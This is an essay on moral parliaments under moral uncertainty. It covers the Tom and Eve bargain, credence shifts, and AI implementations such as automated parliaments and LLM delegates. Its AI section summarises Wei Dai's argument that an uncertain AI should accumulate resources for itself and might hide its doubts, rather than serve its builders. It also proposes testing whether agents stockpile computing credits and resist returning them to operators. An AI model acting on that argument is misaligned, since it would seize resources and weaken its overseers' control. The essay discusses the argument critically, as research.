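Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares much more about the near future. Both think there is a 50% chance that the universe can support at least 3^^^3 computational operations, a number far too large to write out, and a 50% chance that it can support only about 10^120. They agree that if the lower figure turns out to be right, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If the higher one does, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

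In dollars, Tom does badly. He has an even chance of losing $1 million and an even chance of gaining $100,000, so he loses $450,000 on average. But a vast universe could contain so much more happiness that Tom values money there far more, because it might slightly raise the chance that things go well. If a dollar in the vast universe is worth *r* times as much to him as a dollar in the limited one, the deal is worth

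0.5 × 100,000 × r − 0.5 × 1,000,000

to him, which is positive whenever *r* is more than 10. Eve values a dollar about equally in either universe, so she gains $450,000 on average. Both should sign.

Wei Dai then replaces Tom and Eve with delegates in one person's moral parliament, who trade votes instead of money. At Tom's rate of exchange, utilitarian delegates with 50 of the 100 seats would give up all 50 in the limited universe in return for five extra seats in the vast one. Wei Dai thought the best guess in cosmology at the time was that the universe is limited. If so, the utilitarian delegates have lost their bet, and the parliament is now effectively controlled by delegates who care little about astronomical waste, meaning the loss of the value that the universe's unused resources could have produced.

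This result would weaken the case for large-scale acquisition, because the delegates with the most use for a galaxy's worth of materials would have sold their votes in the universe where the decision-maker actually lives. The remaining delegates might still want a higher income, but an egoist who discounts the future at 10% a year won't want to leave money in an investment that returns 7%, let alone pay for a project that matures in a million years.

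One commenter on the post replied that delegates should make deals that depend on later discoveries instead of redistributing resources unconditionally. That is good advice in general, but Tom and Eve's deal already depends on a discovery. As another commenter noted, both sides want Tom's delegates to lose power under the deal if the future turns out to be short.

Another objection was that one side might be unable to deliver. In a vast universe, Eve's side would owe Tom's side years of extra work for the long term, and a person making such large sacrifices may burn out and get less done. If the decision-maker couldn't do that work, Tom's delegates would have no reason to keep their side of the bargain. The objection is stronger for promises of effort than for promises of money, which is easier to hand over. The same discussion includes a suggestion that no deal is necessary. A philanthropist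 who learns that the universe is vast should give more to long-term causes because they have become more valuable, and should give less if it turns out to be limited. However, that gives no reason to follow the deal's much more extreme terms.

Wei Dai admitted the puzzle was a reason to be more sceptical of moral parliaments, but thought it also affected other approaches. Theories that can trade will make deals like Tom and Eve's, but without trade the decision-maker will sometimes choose an option that every theory ranks no higher than an alternative. In richard_ngo's (2019) thread *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Wei Dai called the puzzle a central open problem for the parliament and for moral uncertainty in general, and was surprised that philosophers had done so little work on it.

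John_Maxwell suggested in richard_ngo's thread that all delegates could share one discount rate, or that each combination of altruism or egoism with a high or low rate could have its own delegate. He also wondered whether similar problems would reappear. They probably would, because the trade depends on how much more Tom values resources in the vast universe than in the limited one, compared with Eve. An egoist who cared equally about every year of their own life would still have little use for 3^^^3 operations, and would be glad to trade away influence in the vast universe.

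A later commenter worried that the decision-maker would be ruled by the "dead hand" of evidence they no longer accept. The commenter proposed honouring only the contracts that the delegates would have made earlier if they had known what they know now. That would cancel Tom's debt, since nobody who knew that the universe was limited would give up anything for influence in a vast one. But it would also cancel Eve's debt if the universe turned out to be vast. Delegates could then gain nothing from this bet, or from any other deal in which they insure each other against uncertain facts.

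It is also unclear why anybody should honour a bargain that never took place. Few people were using a moral parliament before they read about cosmology. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Wei Dai (2018) restated the argument as a claim that it would be rational to act as if one had made the bargain, because one should have made it, and accepted that a total utilitarian might reject this. The argument fits best with updateless decision theory, under which an agent should follow the policy it would have chosen before learning the facts. Commenters on the original post doubted whether anyone knew how to apply that theory to human beings.

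A trust that splits Jane's fund 60 to 40 avoids most of these difficulties, because she actually sets it up and both delegates know roughly what they are getting. The case for honouring a bargain seems much weaker when the bargain is hypothetical and one side would have agreed to give up everything.

### When credences change

Tom and Eve learn about the universe, but a decision-maker may also change their mind about ethics. If seats are allocated by credence, a theory may have far more or far fewer seats when the parliament divides the proceeds of an acquisition than it had when the parliament voted for the acquisition.

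The possibility that seats will change threatens agreement less than it might appear. Suppose two delegates have 50 seats each, and a fund will double from 1 to 2. Before it does, the decision-maker will read some moral philosophy that is equally likely to raise her credence in the first theory to 80% or lower it to 20%. If she then divides the fund by credence, each delegate has an even chance of getting 1.6 or 0.4. The average is 1, which is what each would get if the seats never changed, so delegates who value money in proportion to its amount have no new reason to refuse.

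The firm was different because the decision-maker expected her credence to fall. If someone expects good evidence to lower her credence in a theory on average, she should lower it now, so a predictable decline usually has another cause, such as the influence of colleagues or a growing taste for comfort. It therefore seems reasonable to let delegates use promises to protect their shares against such drift, while still letting the shares change when the decision-maker learns something.

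Delegates who bargain once for a whole lifetime might not accept the second part of that rule. A commenter on the Tom and Eve post thought that a single bargain should include a branch for each way the credences might change, weighted by its probability. But if the delegates valued money logarithmically, an even chance of 80% or 20% of the fund would be worth only as much to them as a guaranteed 40%, so both would rather agree in advance to split it equally. This would insure each delegate against the discovery that its theory is probably wrong, and the decision-maker would have to ignore whatever she learned about ethics.

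Delegates who value money in proportion to its amount would also vote against funding research into which theory is correct, because they expect the same share with or without the research.

One suggestion from an online discussion is for each delegate to make predictions on the assumption that their own theory is correct. If the evidence points to the correct theory 80% of the time, each delegate then expects to get

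0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

of the fund instead of 0.5. The two expectations add up to 136%, so they can't both be right, but each delegate is only asking what would happen if their theory were correct. Logarithmic delegates would now reject the fixed split too, because on this assumption they rate their prospects as highly as a guaranteed 61%.

Delegates who think this way would wait for the evidence even if the fund shrank by up to about 26% in the meantime, since 0.68 × 0.74 is still slightly more than 0.5. If both theories used the same scale, a decision-maker following MEC would accept a bigger loss. They would give everything to whichever cause the evidence favoured, so the money would go to the right cause 80% of the time instead of 50%, and waiting would be worthwhile unless the fund lost more than 37.5% of its value.

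## Moral parliaments proposed and tested for AI systems

A decision-maker who expects to learn more about ethics has a reason to save money for later. Wei Dai, who devised the Tom and Eve puzzle, thinks a philosophically competent AI would have the same reason to gather resources, and might do so instead of just serving the people who built it. Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, expect moral uncertainty to have nearly the opposite effect, and propose a parliament of AI delegates to restrain AI systems that seek power.

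### Restraint or accumulation

Ouwerx and colleagues worry that instrumental convergence could lead an AI to disempower humanity, so they would have it consult an Automated Moral Parliament whenever it faced a morally contentious question. The delegates represent utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by rules) and virtue ethics (which asks what a person of good character would do). They propose answers, revise one another's proposals and score the results, and the AI acts on the winning proposal. An AI would find it harder to game several theories than one, and the parliament would be fast and cheap enough to check far more decisions than a panel of people could.

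This works only if the delegates would give bids for power low scores. Ouwerx and colleagues don't argue that they would, and if more resources are useful under nearly every theory, the delegates might give some bids fairly high scores.

Dai's argument, in *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody has settled what values are, so a competent thinker, human or AI, should be uncertain about it.
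2. Some plausible answers conflict with always doing what humans want. If there are objective moral truths, for example, an AI should probably follow them where humans are mistaken.
3. A competent AI therefore can't be sure that serving humans is right.
4. A competent person who is this uncertain should accumulate generally useful resources, avoid moral catastrophes in the meantime, and use the resources after solving moral philosophy. Dai calls this "option value maximization".
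5. A competent AI should do the same on its own account.

Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence its motives, and thinks this is true of current designs. If so, training an AI to be more aligned could distort its philosophical reasoning or teach it to hide its doubts.

The two arguments differ on where the AI's aims come from. Ouwerx and colleagues assume that the AI already has aims and that the moral theories check how it pursues them. Dai assumes that the AI is trying to do what the correct theory recommends, so not knowing which theory is correct gives it a reason to keep its options open. The same delegates could confirm both expectations. Most would object to an AI deceiving its owners to get more computing power, but they might well recommend investing an idle budget.

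Step 5 is the most doubtful. Moral uncertainty may be a reason for somebody to hold resources until the moral questions are answered, but it doesn't follow that the AI should hold them. Dai would presumably reply that humans are too bad at philosophy and strategy to look after them well.

One commenter suggested that an AI could value being corrigible, meaning open to correction by the people in charge of it. Dai answered that a competent agent would be uncertain about that value too. The commenter thought this confused what an agent values now with its beliefs about what is ultimately good, and that an agent could firmly value correction while being very unsure about what is ultimately good. Another commenter, replying to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed dividing the work between systems that research philosophy, systems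 that plan on behalf of people, and tools that only follow instructions. No system would then have both doubts about values and a reason to act on them for itself, although the commenter wasn't sure that this would remove the conflict.

### How the automated parliament chooses

Each delegate in the Automated Moral Parliament consists of three models. A generator proposes an answer, a modifier revises the other delegates' answers, and an evaluator scores the finished versions from 0 to 1. In one example, 20 people on a desert island must share a limited supply of food. The utilitarian delegate suggests dividing the food according to how much each person can contribute. The virtue ethicist adds that people should donate any extra food, and the deontologist makes the donation an obligation.

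The delegates are supposed to believe that proportional chances voting will decide, as in Newberry and Ord's parliament. In fact, the answer with the highest credence-weighted score wins. The last step is therefore a form of MEC in which no theory can give a score below 0 or above 1. That limits fanaticism, but it also limits how strongly a delegate can object. The paper's example data include these scores, which people chose by hand:

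| Answer | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starving person may steal food | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Stealing is wrong even for someone in need | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With equal credence in the three theories, the parliament advises against stealing. If deontology and virtue ethics share the remaining credence equally, the advice changes once credence in utilitarianism passes 50%. A deontologist can't prevent this by objecting more strongly, because the score is already 0.

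Ouwerx and colleagues tested only the evaluators. They gave the 2023 versions of Claude, Bard and ChatGPT 40 scored examples, then asked them to score 20 more answers according to each theory. For comparison, they had the same chatbots give each answer a single score without seeing any examples.

| Total squared error | Claude | Bard | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 4.60 | 12.23 | 10.6 |
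| One score per theory | 2.98 | 3.39 | 3.78 |
| Reduction | 35.2% | 72.3% | 64.3% |

The comparison's design favours the parliament because its evaluators had examples to learn from and a single score can't match three different ones. For example, people scored the answer that even a harmless lie is wrong 1 for deontology, 0.1 for utilitarianism and 0.8 for virtue ethics. The best possible single score is about 0.63, which leaves a total squared error of 0.45. The test does show that these chatbots could imitate people's judgements about the three theories with a typical error of 0.22 to 0.25.

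Delegates in the test did not bargain and could not build up resources for later. However, the paper's sample answers, which Claude wrote, include responses to a question about making money by reselling tickets. The deontologist calls it unfair exploitation, the virtue ethicist disapproves, and the utilitarian accepts it if it increases attendance. None of them considers what their theory could do with the profits, even though that consideration is supposed to make delegates agree.

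### Ecoffet and Lehman's voting agents

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) describes an early experiment in which two ethical theories guided one agent. Reinforcement learning normally trains software to take the actions that earn the most reward. In this experiment, each theory had its own reward, and a voting method combined them.

In one method, called Nash voting, every theory gets the same budget of votes and spends it for or against actions as events unfold. The program weights the votes by credence. The theories learn to vote by competing with each other, ideally until neither could do better by changing its strategy. (This is a Nash equilibrium, a different idea from the Nash bargaining solution.)

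In the other method, variance voting, the program sets each theory's votes. It works out how strongly each theory prefers each action, then rescales these preferences so that their variance, averaged over the situations the agent meets, is the same for every theory.

Ecoffet and Lehman tried both methods on simple grid versions of the trolley problem. In one version, the agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit a larger group. With ten people in the group, the theories score the options as follows:

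| | Push the man | Divert the trolley | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −10 |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Under Nash voting, the agent almost never diverted the trolley, even though diverting looks like a good compromise. The theory with more credence put its whole voting budget on its favourite option and won. Variance voting easily produced the compromise. If we equalize the variances over this choice alone, diverting wins whenever credence in utilitarianism is between about 23% and 88%.

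Nash voting did sometimes lead to the compromise when training gave the theories no information about which opponent they faced. This fits Newberry and Ord's reason for deceiving their delegates, which is that a delegate who knows they will win has no reason to bargain.

The fault in variance voting was instead that adding an option could change how the agent chose between the others, which also affected the grant-maker Abdullah when someone proposed injecting rats. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" button that utilitarianism scored at −300 and deontology at −10. Neither theory favoured pressing it, but adding it made the agent less willing to divert a trolley from a group towards one person. With ten people in the group, and variance equalized over this choice alone, the button raises the credence in utilitarianism needed to divert the trolley from 50% to about 77%.

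In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiment, the agent couldn't acquire resources, but the theories could save votes. When two trolley problems were run in a row on one budget, the theories learned to save votes for the second if little was at stake in the first. Each theory could save its own votes without the others' consent, and the savings didn't grow, so the experiment can't show whether theories would agree to build up a common fund.

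Ecoffet and Lehman also wondered whether a theory might learn to create emergencies that make its rivals use up their votes. They didn't test this, but the possibility would give a delegate good reason to worry about who controls new resources.

### The Moral Parliament Tool

The research organization Rethink Priorities built its Moral Parliament Tool for donors. A user sets the number of delegates for each worldview and chooses from 19 hypothetical charitable projects. The tool scores each project on each worldview, taking into account the size of the project's effects, its risks, and how much weight the worldview gives to the beneficiaries and the kind of benefit. An allocation rule then uses the scores to divide the budget.

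One demonstration models effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Using a 2019 survey, Rethink Priorities gave about two-thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarians. The delegates chose among nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Where the money goes |
|---|---|
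| Follow the most probable worldview | Catastrophic risk |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | Several causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Nash bargaining, or proportional shares | The widest spread of projects |

The delegates and projects are the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from the rule. Factual assumptions also matter a good deal. In a parliament with equal numbers of delegates for all the worldviews, a project to raise awareness of existential threats did badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When Rethink Priorities made the project's assumed effects ten times larger, MEC and Nash bargaining favoured it, but approval voting still didn't.

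The tool covers only how to spend a fixed budget now, and saving isn't one of its projects. Adding it would be awkward, because the tool requires information about who will benefit from each project, and the beneficiaries of a savings fund depend on who controls it later. The user would have to decide how the fund will be used before the delegates could score it. Rethink Priorities also warns that numerical scores may misrepresent deontologists, who might care more about what is permissible. Deontologists are also the delegates most likely to object to how someone acquires resources.

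Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* comes closer to the question of resource acquisition, since new members, donors and good press are all resources. Its four worldviews favor different movements: a large one, a small one devoted mainly to AI safety, a highly committed one with many causes, and one that appeals to mainstream philanthropists. The five projects include campus groups, AI safety fellowships and an advertising campaign for a giving pledge. However, every project builds the movement, so the delegates can't choose to spend the money directly on good causes. Rethink Priorities offers the model as a template and doesn't endorse its conclusions, because it lacks reliable data on how well such projects work.

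### Whose idea of a good compromise?

If the rule matters this much, we might ask which one people find most reasonable. In Moore and colleagues' health policy scenarios, people preferred multiplying benefits to adding them, especially when they saw charts. Where the two methods disagreed and participants saw only the numbers, 116 of 216 answers (54%) matched multiplication and 37 (17%) matched addition. The share matching multiplication rose to 76% with a chart in which larger areas represented larger sums, even though this chart should have favored addition.

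The researchers also tested language models on the scenarios. GPT-4, the best-performing model, favoured multiplication even more strongly than people did. But it did surprisingly badly when both methods recommended the same policy. In scenarios built from three possible values, it beat random guessing in only one of four conditions, though it did so in all four when the values varied more widely. So GPT-4 was apparently not just multiplying, and its agreement with people when the methods recommended different policies is weak evidence that it applied the same idea of a compromise.

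Neither the people nor the models could choose to wait for larger benefits, and the researchers didn't vary what would happen without an agreement. The results therefore give some support to the Nash product for choosing between fixed proposals, but don't show whether people would want to acquire resources first.

### Language models as delegates

More recent work has language models argue for ethical theories. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, ran two debates about allocating ventilators, each with six AI personas. One panel included a Catholic bioethicist and a care theorist, and the other replaced them with a Kantian and a legal adviser. Both panels chose a lottery weighted for clinical need and fairness, and refused to take ventilators away from patients already using them. Zohny concludes that the choice of perspectives can materially change the outcome, though in these two debates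 it changed the arguments and voting coalitions but not the policy. Neither panel had to decide whether to acquire more ventilators.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes a more controlled design in which two agents negotiate over a clinical allocation, and only one of them receives a document setting out an ethical framework, such as egalitarianism or libertarianism. Everything else stays the same, so researchers can attribute differences in the results to the framework. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instead has a single model simulate a negotiation among all the parties. Its prompt tells the model that the bargainers are trying to maximize mutual benefit, so this method would be a poor test of whether they would reach a deal.

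Language models acting as delegates may also fail to stick to their assigned theories. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) examines whether a model can apply one ethical stance consistently when the wording of a dilemma changes. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) compares the ratings models give privately after a group discussion with those they give alone, and finds that the ratings after discussion are more utilitarian. If discussion makes every delegate more utilitarian, they might agree to acquire resources because they have drifted away from their theories.

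*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) comes close to the question of saving resources, but it presents a theory and does not test it. In its example, a firefighting robot in a blockaded country can rescue an unconscious patient or save a store of insulin that might later treat dozens of people. Szabo and Modgil argue that a small robot predicts distant consequences badly, so it should give utilitarianism less credence when evaluating saving the insulin than when evaluating the rescue.

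They prove that under such a scheme, MEC and many similar methods can reject an option that every theory prefers. Suppose acquiring resources scores 10 on utilitarianism and 2 on deontology, while staying put scores 8 and 1. With equal credences, acquisition averages 6 and staying put 4.5, so the robot acquires resources. But if the robot gives utilitarianism a tenth of its usual weight when evaluating acquisition, its credence in utilitarianism for that option falls to about 9%. Acquisition then averages about 2.7, and the robot stays put even though both theories rank acquisition higher. MEC is therefore guaranteed to accept whatever every delegate accepts only if credences are the same for every option.

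Kolker and colleagues let their planner take a resource, the neighbour's insulin, but Hal needs it immediately. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) contains the only proposal that explicitly offers delegates more resources for later. Dale and Saad worry that an AI might abandon a value after hearing that evolution, rather than moral truth, explains why humans hold it. To prevent this, they propose a parliament of AIs that acts only when its members largely agree.

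To test it, they suggest having three copies of GPT-4 play a utilitarian, a deontologist and a defender of common-sense morality. The researchers would show the copies fabricated evidence against the belief that premature death is bad, then ask them to vote on killing a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget for the parliament. The person would be hypothetical, but the copies wouldn't be told this. A single vote against would block the killing.

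If each member had an independent 10% chance of voting in favour, all three would do so only once in a thousand trials. But three copies of one model might fall for the same argument, which would make the parliament hardly safer than one member. Dale and Saad suggest making the members more diverse, and perhaps preventing them from making deals. Even if someone ran the test, a refusal would show only that the members wouldn't kill for a larger budget; they might still want one.

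### An experiment with an option to accumulate

None of this work has tested whether delegates for different theories would agree to acquire resources for later use. A suitable experiment could give three delegates a budget of £100:

- A patient delegate with 50 of the 100 seats values money for their cause equally now or later.
- An urgent delegate with 30 seats gives later money a weight of 0.4.
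- A constraint delegate with 20 seats is patient too, but their theory forbids deception.

The parliament could spend the money now, leave it idle, double it in an honest fund, or triple it in a fund that misleads its customers. It would have to invest everything or nothing. The researchers would keep the delegates the same and vary four things:

- **The decision rule:** a majority, two-thirds, unanimity (which gives everyone a veto), or the highest credence-weighted score.
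- **The disagreement point:** idle money, an immediate split by credence, or a random dictator.
- **The later use:** binding shares agreed in advance, or another vote when the money arrives.
- **The constraint:** the dishonest fund is either on the agenda or off it.

That makes 48 versions. With the dishonest fund off the agenda, the acceptance rule gives the smallest share of the doubled fund that each delegate should accept:

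| If the talks fail | Patient | Urgent | Constraint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The money stays idle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The delegates split it now | 25% | 37.5% | 10% | 72.5% |
| A random dictator decides | 50% | 37.5% | 20% | 107.5% |

Under unanimity and binding shares, the delegates should therefore agree to invest in the first two cases but not the third. Under a majority or two-thirds rule, the patient and constraint delegates have 70 votes and can invest without the urgent delegate. If the dishonest fund is on the agenda, the patient and urgent delegates can choose it with their 80 votes, unless the constraint delegate has a veto. Changing the disagreement point should not affect the credence-weighted score, which is a useful check that the experiment is working.

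The most informative comparison would be between binding shares and a later vote. If delegates invested equally often under both, that would support the view that they want more resources however those are later used. If they agreed to invest far less often without binding shares, that would suggest they must first settle how the resources will be used. With 50 independent games per version, each side of the comparison would have 1,200 games and a margin of error of about three percentage points.

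Supplying the scores would test how well models bargain, but not whether actual ethical theories have a use for money. The researchers should repeat the games with delegates who receive only a description of a theory and must judge the options themselves. They should also check that each delegate applies the theory consistently, and take private votes before and after the discussion. Showing delegates the vote counts would also help, since the models in the earlier veto experiment often missed good deals without them.

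This would still leave Dai's assumption untested, because an AI delegate can recommend saving without being inclined to accumulate anything itself. To test it, researchers could give an AI agent a task in a closed environment where it can collect more computing credits than it needs. One version of the agent would be confident in a single ethical theory, another would be uncertain between several, and a third would have the same uncertainty but need a parliament's approval for each acquisition. Dai's argument suggests that the uncertain agent would stockpile credits and be reluctant to return them when its operator asked. Ouwerx and colleagues would expect the parliament to reduce the stockpile. The confident agent is needed for comparison because instrumental convergence gives it a reason to collect credits too.
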